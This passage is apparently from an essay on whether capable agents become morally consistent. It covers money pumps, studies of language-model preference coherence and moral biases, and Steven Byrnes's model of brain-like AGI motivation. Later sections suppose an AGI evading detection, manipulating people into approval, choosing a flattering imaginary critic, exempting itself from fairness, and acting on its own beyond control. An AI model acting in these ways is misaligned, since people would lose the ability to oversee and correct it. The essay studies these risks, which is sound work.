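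Cherniak, who expanded these ideas in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, thinks an agent has to remove some of its inconsistencies. If someone's supposed beliefs constantly contradicted each other and he never did anything about it, we would stop saying he believed them. But no agent with limited time and memory can test all its beliefs together, and trying would be foolish when it has other things to do. Cherniak concludes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality."

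An agent with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs to compare. Comparing pairs isn't enough, because three beliefs can conflict even when no two of them do. The girl's principle, her view of the employer's terms and her verdict on the servant can't all be true, although any two of them can be true together. A million beliefs contain about 170 quadrillion groups of three, and conflicts can involve larger groups.

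Computer scientists study a simplified version of this problem, which asks whether a formula that joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of which statements are true and which are false. A hundred statements allow 2<sup>100</sup> combinations. A computer that tried a million every second could need 40 million billion years.

Better methods skip most of the combinations, but nobody has found one that is fast for every formula as formulas get longer. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, and that a fast general method for finding answers would give fast methods for every other problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists suspect that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. According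 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many regard this conjecture, that P is not equal to NP, as the most fundamental in the field.

This result concerns the hardest cases, and computers solve many large practical cases quickly. A more capable agent could therefore check far more of its beliefs than a person can. It would probably also have more beliefs to check, since anything it learned could conflict with something it already believed.

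Computing power also can't determine what counts as a moral inconsistency. The man with the ten pounds contradicts himself only if the difference between a shop and a customer is irrelevant. A computer could quickly compare every pair of his opinions, but it couldn't identify the inconsistent pairs without a standard for which differences matter.

The effort of checking mainly explains failures at step 3 of the extension argument, where the agent has to notice the conflict. Participants in *Fallible but improvable* who saw both cases on one screen had little to search for, yet they still left a quarter of their inconsistencies unchanged. If a better reasoner never failed at step 3 or step 4, and the earlier guesses for the other steps are right, the whole argument would succeed about one time in six, up from one in twelve.

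### Money pumps

Suppose a man prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice, and juice to coffee, and will pay 10p to swap his drink for one he likes better. He starts with a coffee. A stallholder offers him juice for it, and he pays 10p. She then offers tea for the juice, and he pays another 10p. Finally she offers coffee for the tea, and he pays a third time. He now has a coffee again and is 30p poorer, and she can make the same three offers again.

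Philosophers call this a money pump, and it works because the man's preferences form a circle. Someone's preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C, and transitive preferences contain no such circles.

Moral judgements can form a cycle too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that helps choose military targets. Attacking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking the second would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site. The system might judge attacking the first worse than attacking the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. It could give a decent reason for each judgement, but no ranking of the targets would fit all three.

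Some AI safety researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that capable agents will lose preferences like these. An agent that keeps paying to return to where it started gets less of what it wants, so a process that makes agents better at getting what they want should remove such preferences. People often conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent will act as if it maximised expected utility. This means it will act as if it gave every outcome a score and always chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average score.

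The philosopher Elliott Thornley breaks this conclusion down into four conditions the agent would have to satisfy: transitivity, completeness, independence and continuity. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Independence and continuity concern gambles. Independence, for example, requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and some third outcome to a gamble between B and that outcome at the same odds.

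In *There are no coherence theorems* (posted under the initials EJT), Thornley argues that people have been citing theorems that don't exist. The famous theorems show that an agent that satisfies certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, but not that an agent that violates one of them will end up with something worse than it could have had. That conclusion requires further assumptions about how the agent behaves when offered a series of trades.

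Completeness shows why the extra assumptions matter. Suppose a woman can't decide between working as a nurse and working as a musician, and an extra £500 a year for the nursing job doesn't settle it. She isn't indifferent, because then the £500 would have decided it. It seems someone could exploit her. Starting with the better-paid nursing job, she could swap it for the musician's job, then swap that for the nursing job without the £500. Each swap looks acceptable to her, but she ends up £500 a year worse off.

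Thornley answers that she can follow a simple rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She then refuses the second swap, so nobody can exploit her, even though she still has no complete ranking of the jobs. The man with the coffee could also protect himself by looking ahead, since he might refuse the first swap if he saw where the series would end.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley only needs to show that the theorems don't rule out advanced agents with incomplete preferences, and the woman's rule shows this. A critic in the discussion objected that he needed a stronger case against completeness, and against other ways of showing that an incoherent agent can be exploited. That objection would be fair if he were predicting that advanced agents will have incomplete preferences. Money pumps still give an agent a reason to avoid paying for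 nothing, at least if it often meets people who would exploit it, but they don't guarantee that it will end up with one complete and coherent ranking.

### Coherent preferences and unfair ones

Even a perfectly coherent agent could be as unfair as it liked. Suppose an agent ranks three arrangements in this order:

1. Freedom for me, not for you
2. Freedom for both of us
3. Freedom for neither of us

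The agent prefers being the only one free to freedom for both, and freedom for both to freedom for neither. It also prefers being the only one free to freedom for neither, so its preferences are transitive. If it starts with freedom for neither, it will pay to move to freedom for both, and pay again to be the only one free. No series of trades it would accept can bring it back to where it started, so nobody can use it as a money pump. Yet it treats two people differently without naming a relevant difference between them, which moral consistency forbids.

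A fair agent can also have circular preferences. Suppose an official has money for a park, a library or a swimming pool, and decides by majority vote among three residents whose opinions count equally.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
| Cat | Pool | Park | Library |

Ann and Cat prefer the park to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cat prefer the pool to the park. The official's preferences therefore form a circle. This is a version of Condorcet's voting paradox. The official could make her preferences coherent by letting Ann decide everything, but that would be less fair to Ben and Cat.

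A money pump exploits circular preferences, whether they are fair or not. The risk of being exploited this way gives a selfish employer no reason to care about anyone else's freedom. At most, it might make him more efficient at getting what he already wants.

### Whether larger language models have more coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues present the best-known evidence that preferences become more coherent as AI systems improve. They tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, then used its choices to calculate a score for each outcome.

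Larger models had fewer circular preferences, and the largest had them in less than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options. Scores calculated from some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately when the model was larger. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

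However, these preferences were not fair. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Few people would defend this, and most of Uhlmann and colleagues' students said that a victim's nationality should not count. Mazeika and colleagues say that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people over another's when asked directly. A model that did this would make coherent choices that contradict the principle it states.

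Several newer studies agree that models' preferences are fairly coherent:

- *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) repeats the finding that coherence rises with capability. It uses choices between real-world tasks and covers a wider range of models.
- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that between 95.7 and 100 per cent of models' economic choices were transitive. The small Qwen 3 (8B) had the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's frontier models had perfect ones. But the models failed another test of rational choice, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option doesn't change how someone chooses between the first two.
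- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. A single ranking predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. However, there was a gap between the preferences the models stated and how they behaved.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. If a model prefers protecting a small forest to building a stadium, it should also prefer protecting a large forest to building the same stadium. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed on a ladder and one of the other statements if it never became less likely to choose the ladder's statement as that statement improved.

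| Model | Comparisons passed without reasoning | Comparisons passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than the Mini version, and with reasoning it did about as well as the much smaller and older Llama 3.1 (8B), at 60 per cent. Reasoning before answering helped every version of GPT-5.4, but it helped Opus only a little and made GLM-4.5 worse.

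A model fails the test if its preference dips even slightly between two of the seven versions, although most models' choices did move in the right direction overall. But a model that always makes the same choice passes, even if it ignores how good the statement is. This may explain part of Opus's lead, since its average scores hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top. The study is therefore good evidence that the largest model in a family isn't always the most coherent, but weak evidence about which model is most coherent.

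On average, the models did worst on statements about personal freedom, passing 38 per cent of these comparisons without reasoning and 39 per cent with it. For statements about life and species, the averages were 68 and 89 per cent. If the extension argument applied to these models, they would need steady views about freedom in particular, where reasoning hardly helped.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models across a wide range of ability, while Ajayi and colleagues tested mostly recent ones. Coherence might rise steeply among weak models and then level off. The two studies also measured different things. A model can rank a fixed list of outcomes well and still respond erratically when someone makes one of them slightly better.

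Some of the remaining incoherence is more than random variation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined the choices of gpt-oss-20b in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Large inconsistencies were more common than they would be if the model had one ranking and sometimes strayed from it by chance. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that when models estimated how much a person would pay for various items, no single set of values could reproduce their figures. But these models were estimating someone else's preferences, so they may just have been bad at arithmetic or at guessing.

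### Moral judgements that depend on the question

Studies of moral dilemmas give a less favourable picture. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, according to the preprint) with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning they more often recommended doing nothing. In a second study with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might say that a doctor shouldn't report a colleague and, if asked the reverse, that she shouldn't keep quiet.

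*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, he is waiting for your instructions, and the question is whether you will tell him to do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second.

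Within each family, the larger model showed less of this bias. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | "No" to both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 55% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 30% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 49% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 11% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 27% | 64% |
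| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 17% | 82% |

This is the clearest evidence that larger models treat similar cases more consistently, though these are not the most capable models. The figures also overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which AI-simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate of double "no" answers was 30 per cent for these scenarios, compared with 17 per cent for scenarios picked at random from the full set. A few double "no" answers might also be principled, because some people think that actively causing an outcome is worse than allowing it.

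Models were more consistent when prompts told them to consider moral principles before answering. But when omission bias was lower, models sometimes answered "yes" to both versions more often, which is just as inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both versions in 6 per cent of pairs and "yes" to both in 23 per cent.

Newer and stronger models still have the problem with yes-or-no questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families with different amounts of reasoning. He asked whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Every configuration had some bias, and neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how much.

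On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias in either direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored 0.91, mostly because it favoured the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only 0.08 when the answers were "yes" and "no", but when Huang replaced them with neutral labels such as A and B, it scored 0.42, favouring whichever answer affirmed the statement. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned as much as possible, but several clear ones when it didn't reason.

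Much of this inconsistency may come from the format of the answer rather than the moral judgement. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, the results agreed well with the models' ratings on numerical scales (a typical correlation of 0.87). A model that approves and opposes the same act would then be more like someone who ticks the wrong box than someone with a double standard. The difference may not matter much to anyone who acts on the answer, though.

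Wasson and colleagues tested whether models can rank moral wrongs. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4, all without reasoning, which of two violations was worse, covering wrongs such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model judged 12 sets of violations, which differed in severity and in the order of the two options. Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking even loosely, and only 8 did so firmly.

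Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the places where the ranking broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least bad, and emotional harm moved the opposite way. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, but reversing the order still changed its results in half of the comparisons.

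When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, a coherent ranking appeared for four of the five models. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. This raises a doubt about Mazeika and colleagues' results, because they also averaged over the order of the options. But averaging probably doesn't explain their whole trend. A model that always chose the first option would show no preference after averaging, and they found that larger models showed clearer preferences.

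*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested whether more capable models are better at keeping their moral judgements when given bad reasons to abandon them. Across nine models, the more capable ones were less likely to give in to misleading pressure about facts (a correlation of −0.78 between capability and giving in), but no less likely to give in about morality (0.03). The sample is small, and the models' moral answers were right only about half the time to begin with, so some of the answers they gave up may have been guesses.

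We can't learn much from small models about whether capability makes agents more consistent. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from the point of view of a single ethical theory. Up to 78 per cent of the pairs of answers contradicted each other. But they compared only three pairs for each scenario and model, so the highest rates may partly reflect chance.

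Models can also make choices that don't match the reasons they give. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored 13 models on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on general ethical principles. Nearly all the models gave justifications typical of the highest stages, but some gave them for choices typical of lower stages. This resembles Haidt's account of human reasoning.

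### Whether language models repair their inconsistencies

Most of these studies asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model had no record of its other answers. Such studies show whether the model's judgements agree, but not whether it would do anything about a conflict it could see. Similarly, the philosophers who each saw the trolley cases in only one order could not see whether the other order would have changed their answers.

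*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model brings its opinions into line with what it has already said. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. Its opinion moved in the direction of the essay, and moved much further when they gave it the illusion of choosing which essay to write.

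Cognitive dissonance theory predicts this effect of choice in people, but 39 laboratories failed to find it in the large replication. GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from human writing, which includes many accounts of the original experiments. It may also have continued the conversation in the way that best fit the essay, without anything like discomfort. Lehr and colleagues say it remains unclear how closely the process resembles attitude change in people.

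Whatever the cause, GPT-4o became more consistent by agreeing with what it had just written, and the researchers had decided what it would write. If someone got such a model to write in favour of the employer, its opinion might move towards keeping the servant indoors.

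## How a brain-like AGI would handle its own inconsistencies

A brain-like AGI would have motives that work roughly as ours do, so it might tolerate its inconsistencies for the same reasons that people tolerate theirs. Because nobody has built such an AGI, predictions about it depend on a theory of human motivation. Steven Byrnes has developed a theory for this purpose.

### How thoughts get their valence

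In the introduction to his *Valence series* (2023), Byrnes proposes that the brain gives every thought a valence, which is how attractive or aversive the thought is. Suppose it occurs to you to open the window. If the thought has positive valence, it stays in your mind and you probably get up and do it. If it has negative valence, your brain drops it and finds another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that swims straight while things are going well and otherwise tumbles until it faces a random new direction.

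Valence belongs to thoughts rather than actions, so the same trip can be appealing as "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" but not as "I'll go to that cold, noisy gym." The girl could likewise dislike the thought of a servant who has to ask before going out, but like the thought of a well-run household, without noticing that both thoughts are about the same arrangement.

According to Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* (2023), all valence comes originally from innate drives. Some make pain bad and make food good when you are hungry, while others produce compassion, a desire for revenge and a concern for status. A learning algorithm then spreads valence from one thought to another. If you often open Twitter and see that someone liked your post, opening Twitter becomes attractive too. After enough steps like this, a drive can give valence to something as abstract as justice for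 the oppressed.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of Byrnes's work, divides the brain into a learning system that models the world and makes plans, and a steering system that teaches the first what to aim for. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the steering system. They could give the AGI human drives, leave some out or add new ones.

### Moral reasoning as a series of thoughts

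Byrnes thinks moral reasoning works the same way as other thinking. A man working out what is right may picture a child suffering, remind himself not to rush to judgement, and then wonder what his friends would say. Each thought has a valence. If he notices that some of his preferences conflict, they compete as he goes on thinking, while his brain keeps adjusting his beliefs and desires.

On Byrnes's account, an argument moves someone only if it appeals to something they already care about. He imagines telling someone to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops because otherwise the number would be odd, which gives the listener no reason to care. If he is right, the same goes for inconsistency. Someone for whom the thought "these two verdicts conflict" has no valence can think it and move on, like the man with the ten pounds. Step 4 of the extension argument then requires a separate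 motive, which reasoning alone can't supply.

The model also explains how people can sincerely hold values that hardly affect what they do. When a smoker announces that he is going to quit, the thought his brain evaluates is mostly about making the announcement, including how his listener will take it. Quitting counts for much less because it lies in the future. Byrnes defines a person's values as more or less whatever the person says they are, and he thinks it is normal for someone to value being a good friend and still be a bad one. He would expect that person to feel bad about it, deny it, avoid thinking about it or make an excuse. Only feeling bad puts any pressure on the person to change, and Patrick Henry lived with that feeling for decades.

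Byrnes suspects that the outcome of moral reflection depends on the order in which people consider things, because their early conclusions change how they reflect later. In mathematics, by contrast, the order in which people prove theorems doesn't affect which theorems follow from the axioms. Someone who has come to like the idea of trusting her gut will handle the next conflict differently from someone who has come to like following arguments wherever they lead. Two people who began alike could reach very different views, and a third could cycle through the same views forever. Byrnes also expects people to reach different conclusions because their drives differ in strength. Rawls left open whether there is one reflective equilibrium or several, and on Byrnes's account some people might not reach any.

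### An illustration with invented numbers

People with mixed feelings about the gym may think of their resolution to go, then the noise, then the resolution again. Because each thought keeps leading to the other, Byrnes expects the two thoughts' valences to move closer together. The following illustration applies this to a moral conflict, using invented numbers and a rule far simpler than anything in a brain.

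Suppose an AGI manages a house where Ann works and which she isn't allowed to leave. Its thought "denying Ann freedom is unfair" has a valence of −6, and its thought "it keeps things running" has a valence of +4. Each time the AGI alternates between them, each valence moves towards the other by a tenth of the gap between them. The gap starts at 10, so the valences first move to −5 and +3. The table also shows what happens if "it keeps things running" starts at +8.

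| Alternations | "Unfair" (other thought starts at +4) | "Keeps things running" (starts at +4) | "Unfair" (other thought starts at +8) | "Keeps things running" (starts at +8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | +4.0 | −6.0 | +8.0 |
| 1 | −5.0 | +3.0 | −4.6 | +6.6 |
| 5 | −2.6 | +0.6 | −1.3 | +3.3 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| 20 | −1.1 | −0.9 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

With a starting valence of +4, both thoughts settle near −1. The AGI mildly dislikes the arrangement however it thinks of it, and will probably let Ann go out. With a starting valence of +8, both settle near +1 and Ann stays indoors. The AGI thinks about the same things in the same way both times, so the outcome depends only on the initial strength of the valences.

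The fairness judgement also gets much weaker in both cases. Even in the AGI that lets Ann out, the valence goes from −6 to about −1, so that AGI may object less to the next arrangement of this kind.

A real conflict might never settle, because innate drives would keep interfering. Ann's unhappiness might upset the AGI every time it thought of her, while the smooth running of the house kept pleasing it. If each alternation also pulled both valences a tenth of the way back to their starting points of −6 and +4, they would level off at about −2.7 and +0.7. The AGI would still dislike the arrangement when it thought of Ann and like it when it thought of the house.

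None of this requires the AGI to care about treating like cases alike. Valence spreads between thoughts that come up together, even when they have nothing relevant in common. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes imagines a world where murderers tend to wear purple shirts, and expects people there would start using "purple-shirt-wearing" as an insult. The process can therefore bring two judgements into agreement while being unfair to innocent people who wear purple shirts.

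### Limited attention and motivated reasoning

Some human inconsistency comes from limited memory and too little time to compare cases. An AGI would have less of this trouble. Byrnes imagines one that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person and can consult every book ever written. But it would still have to look for conflicts among its judgements, and in his model it needs a motive to do so.

His example is a person trying to work out how to open a coconut. The pleasant thought of the open coconut keeps the person searching. An engineer looking for ways her design might fail has to keep an unpleasant thought in mind, so she is inclined to stop at the slightest excuse. This is why companies often give the job to a separate "red team", whose members want to find a fault. An AGI that checked its principles for unwelcome implications would be in the engineer's position, and thinking faster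 wouldn't make the task more appealing.

Like Kunda, Byrnes thinks that in motivated reasoning, people's wishes mainly affect what they look for. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent, for example, can search for news about violent socialists, read fifty stories and end up sincerely convinced.

Some evolutionary psychologists argue instead that people evolved to deceive themselves because this makes them better at persuading others. Byrnes grants that this may be true to a small degree, but he doesn't think motivated reasoning depends on such an adaptation. If it did, programmers could leave the adaptation out of an AGI. He thinks the bias arises in any mind that uses its desires to direct its thinking, and that an AGI that couldn't direct its thinking this way would be much less capable.

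In the comments on *Valence & Beliefs*, one reader was not convinced that the bias is as fundamental as Byrnes claims. Another doubted that the brain feeds valence back into the system that generates thoughts, which Byrnes uses to explain why our feelings affect our concepts. The objections are brief, but Byrnes's case also rests on how he thinks the brain works, not on an experiment. If the first reader is right, it might be possible to build an AGI that strongly wants things and still weighs the evidence fairly.

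Byrnes expects a clever AGI to learn habits that correct most of its motivated reasoning, because accurate beliefs are useful. People seldom fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, since they get wet if they are wrong, but they fool themselves much more about politics, where a false belief usually does them no harm.

Being wrong about a moral exemption, like being wrong about politics, has little direct effect on whoever is wrong. An AGI that wrongly believes its design works will find out when the design fails, but if it wrongly believes that Ann doesn't mind staying in, Ann is the one who suffers. So the AGI could become very accurate about the world and stay biased about what it owes to others, just as the threat of money pumps gives an agent no reason to be fair.

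Simon and Read offer a rival account of motivated reasoning in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*. Like Holyoak and Powell, they describe beliefs as a network that settles into a coherent state. This usually works well, but it produces bias when some of the beliefs or connections have too much weight. An AGI that worked like this might feel a strong pull towards coherence and still exempt itself. If its wish to keep the house running had too much weight, its beliefs would shift to fit, and it would end up with a consistent set of reasons for keeping Ann indoors.

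### Approval Reward and the loss of critics

People are bad at catching their own excuses and rely on others to do it, which works only if they care what others think. Byrnes attributes much of that concern to a drive he calls Approval Reward, described in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). You feel good when a friend who is paying attention to you seems pleased, and bad when she seems displeased. Imagining her reaction has a similar effect, so you can feel proud of following a rule when nobody is there. Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day and produces most of the desires people endorse on reflection, as opposed to mere urges.

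He expects a brain-like AGI to have no Approval Reward unless its programmers put it in, and says that nobody yet knows how. Without Approval Reward, he thinks, reflection would hardly change what the AGI wanted. If it wanted two conflicting things, it would probably keep wanting both and divide its time between them. It wouldn't feel guilty about Ann, but it wouldn't be a hypocrite either, because it would have no principle of fairness to violate. The extension argument fails at step 1 for this AGI, however well it reasons.

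An AGI with Approval Reward could change a great deal when it reflected, possibly more than people do, since it might be able to rewrite parts of itself. But the direction of the change would depend on whom it admired. It would be ashamed to make an exception if it admired people who live by their principles, but it could be proud of keeping Ann in if it admired people who keep a house in good order. People don't reliably admire each other for being consistent either.

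The desire for approval might also stop restraining an AGI once it was much more powerful than the people around it. Byrnes debates this with himself, as a pessimist and an optimist, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). The pessimist observes that Byrnes pictures being caught when he is tempted to lie, but a superintelligent AGI could make plans in which getting caught was hardly conceivable. It could also win approval by manipulating people into adoring it.

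The optimist answers that Byrnes is honest because he takes pride in being honest and correct, not really because he fears being caught. He would hate to be caught lying even by someone who wouldn't mind the lie, yet he hardly minds annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. People can also want to look good to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't manipulate. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for some thirty years, stayed fairly sane and humble.

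Byrnes concludes that this kind of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI's motives develop in the right way. His evidence is mostly introspection. Lee is a weak example because he still depended on others to carry out his orders.

A reader of the 2025 essay described another way approval can fail. This person used to imagine the approval of an abstract judge, then deliberately replaced the judge with a fictional character they chose. They had been unhealthily selfless, and after the change they began to feel proud of doing things for their own benefit. This is one person's account, but an AGI might do the same far more thoroughly. It could keep its pride and its wish for approval, but choose an imaginary critic who always took its side.

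### An AGI that dislikes being confused

Byrnes's 2026 proposal tries to make honesty depend less on an audience. He distinguishes two ways someone might come to take pride in knowing about wine. Bob might become a wine expert to please friends who admire wine experts. Or he might simply love wine, find other enthusiasts exciting, and come to admire them. He would then be proud to be an enthusiast himself, because he wanted the approval of people he admired.

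Byrnes suggests modeling an AGI's honesty on Bob's love of wine. Programmers would give the AGI an innate dislike of feeling confused and an innate delight in understanding. It would come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in being like them. He thinks he became scrupulously honest this way himself. He is less hopeful about training an AGI to be honest by having someone approve of its honesty, because seeming honest earns the same approval and is easier to learn.

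This could strengthen the pressure for consistency at steps 3 and 4. Two verdicts that conflict for no apparent reason are confusing, so an AGI like this would have a motive to sort them out. It might even enjoy looking for such conflicts, as red team members enjoy finding faults. It would also be reluctant to tell people that Ann was happy indoors if it had never asked her.

The dislike of confusion could also backfire, because in Byrnes's model a brain tends to drop unpleasant thoughts. An AGI that disliked confusion more than it enjoyed understanding might just stop thinking about Ann.

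The proposal helps much less at step 5. An AGI can clear up its confusion about Ann by deciding that she should be free, or by deciding that fairness doesn't apply to household staff. Both answers are clear, and it could sincerely believe either. Honesty doesn't guarantee step 6 either, because a scrupulously honest AGI might be as frank about keeping Ann in as Henry was about owning slaves.

Byrnes says he hates the plan built on this idea and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he can think of look worse to him. He is also unsure about part of the mechanism that turns a private love of something into pride at sharing it.

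### The value drift dilemma

Even if the programmers got an AGI to start with good values, they would still have to decide whether to let those values change. Byrnes calls this the value drift dilemma. Unless they lock in certain values, such as that torture is wrong, nobody can predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and in its understanding of the world. But locking values in rules out moral growth, and the fixed values may break down when the world no longer fits the concepts behind them.

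Locking in a verdict also affects how the AGI resolves conflicts between its beliefs. If it can't give up the belief that it must obey its owner, but sees that obeying is unfair to Ann, it has to revise its principle of fairness. Programmers in 1750 who locked in the respectable opinions of their day might have built an AGI that could never agree with Pleasants about slavery, though an AGI with nothing locked in might have come to agree with Alexander Stephens.

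Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but where he has to choose, he mostly prefers to leave values open. He points out that human societies already live with this risk, and he hopes that an AGI would look ahead and protect the values that mattered most to it. A reader similarly suggested an AGI that predicts where a change to itself would lead and refuses the change if the result would be torture. The reader added that the AGI should have some built-in willingness to defer to people, so that it didn't defend every arbitrary value it started with.

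Delaying action would help a little. Byrnes would like the first such AGI to study the dangers of more powerful AI and discuss the options with people, without acting on its own, so it would do much of its thinking before it changed the world. But he warns that thinking hard about philosophy could be enough to severely change an AGI's outlook, and much of the extension argument is that kind of thinking.

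### Too much consistency or too little

An AGI that took consistency seriously might extend its principles to conclusions nobody intended. Sympathy Reward, another drive Byrnes considers giving an AGI, makes people feel good when others are happy and bad when they suffer. He thinks this drive alone would lead a superintelligent AGI to maximise pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Most people want others to be happy but would never do this, partly because they also care about what others want for themselves. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would give an AGI the same restraint.

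Byrnes's pessimist worries that the restraint would wear away. An AGI that respected social norms might gradually shift them, without meaning to, until the norms allowed what it had wanted all along. The optimist replies that an AGI capable of planning would notice the pattern and object to it. Byrnes thinks the outcome depends on the strength of Sympathy Reward, which overwhelms everything else if it is too strong and does nothing if it is too weak. There should be a workable strength in between, but he doesn't know what it is.

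Unintended conclusions could also come from the list of beings the AGI cares about. Byrnes is inclined to build it to care about people and not animals, and to have it treat animals well only as far as people want that. A very consistent AGI might ask, as Singer does, what relevant difference justifies this, and conclude that there is none. It might also ask why Ann should be free to leave when it is not. People who share Singer's views would welcome the conclusion about animals, but the programmers would have lost control of what the AGI valued.

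The opposite danger is an AGI that exempts itself and feels fine about it. Most people don't care about the welfare of bacteria, and Byrnes fears an AGI might care as little about ours. He notes that people constantly decide whether to feel for someone or shut them out, and that the decision depends partly on which feels better. A powerful AGI could shut people out without losing anything. If its sense of fairness were based on reciprocity, it could even give a principled reason, since people would have little to offer in return.

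People also exempt those they regard as enemies. Byrnes would build an AGI without the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering. One reader of his 2026 notes suspects this won't work, because the processes that produce friendship also tend to produce enmity. The reader also suspects that a more capable system would resist attempts to separate the two.

Strengthening the pressure for consistency makes it harder for an AGI to exempt itself from its principles but easier for it to reach conclusions nobody wanted. People would therefore want to predict which principles it will extend. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that such predictions get harder as an AI's motives become less like ours, though it cites how well current systems handle unfamiliar situations as a reason for some optimism. Human-like drives make an AGI more predictable only up to a point. Anyone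 who knew only that Henry and Pleasants both condemned slavery would have expected both to free their slaves, but only Pleasants did.

An AGI that explained its conclusions before acting on them would at least give people a chance to object. Byrnes's proposal for an honest AGI that talks but doesn't act would help with this, whether or not it made the AGI more consistent. But he admits that such an AGI could probably convince people of almost anything, and that if it cared enough about the future, it might start acting on its own.
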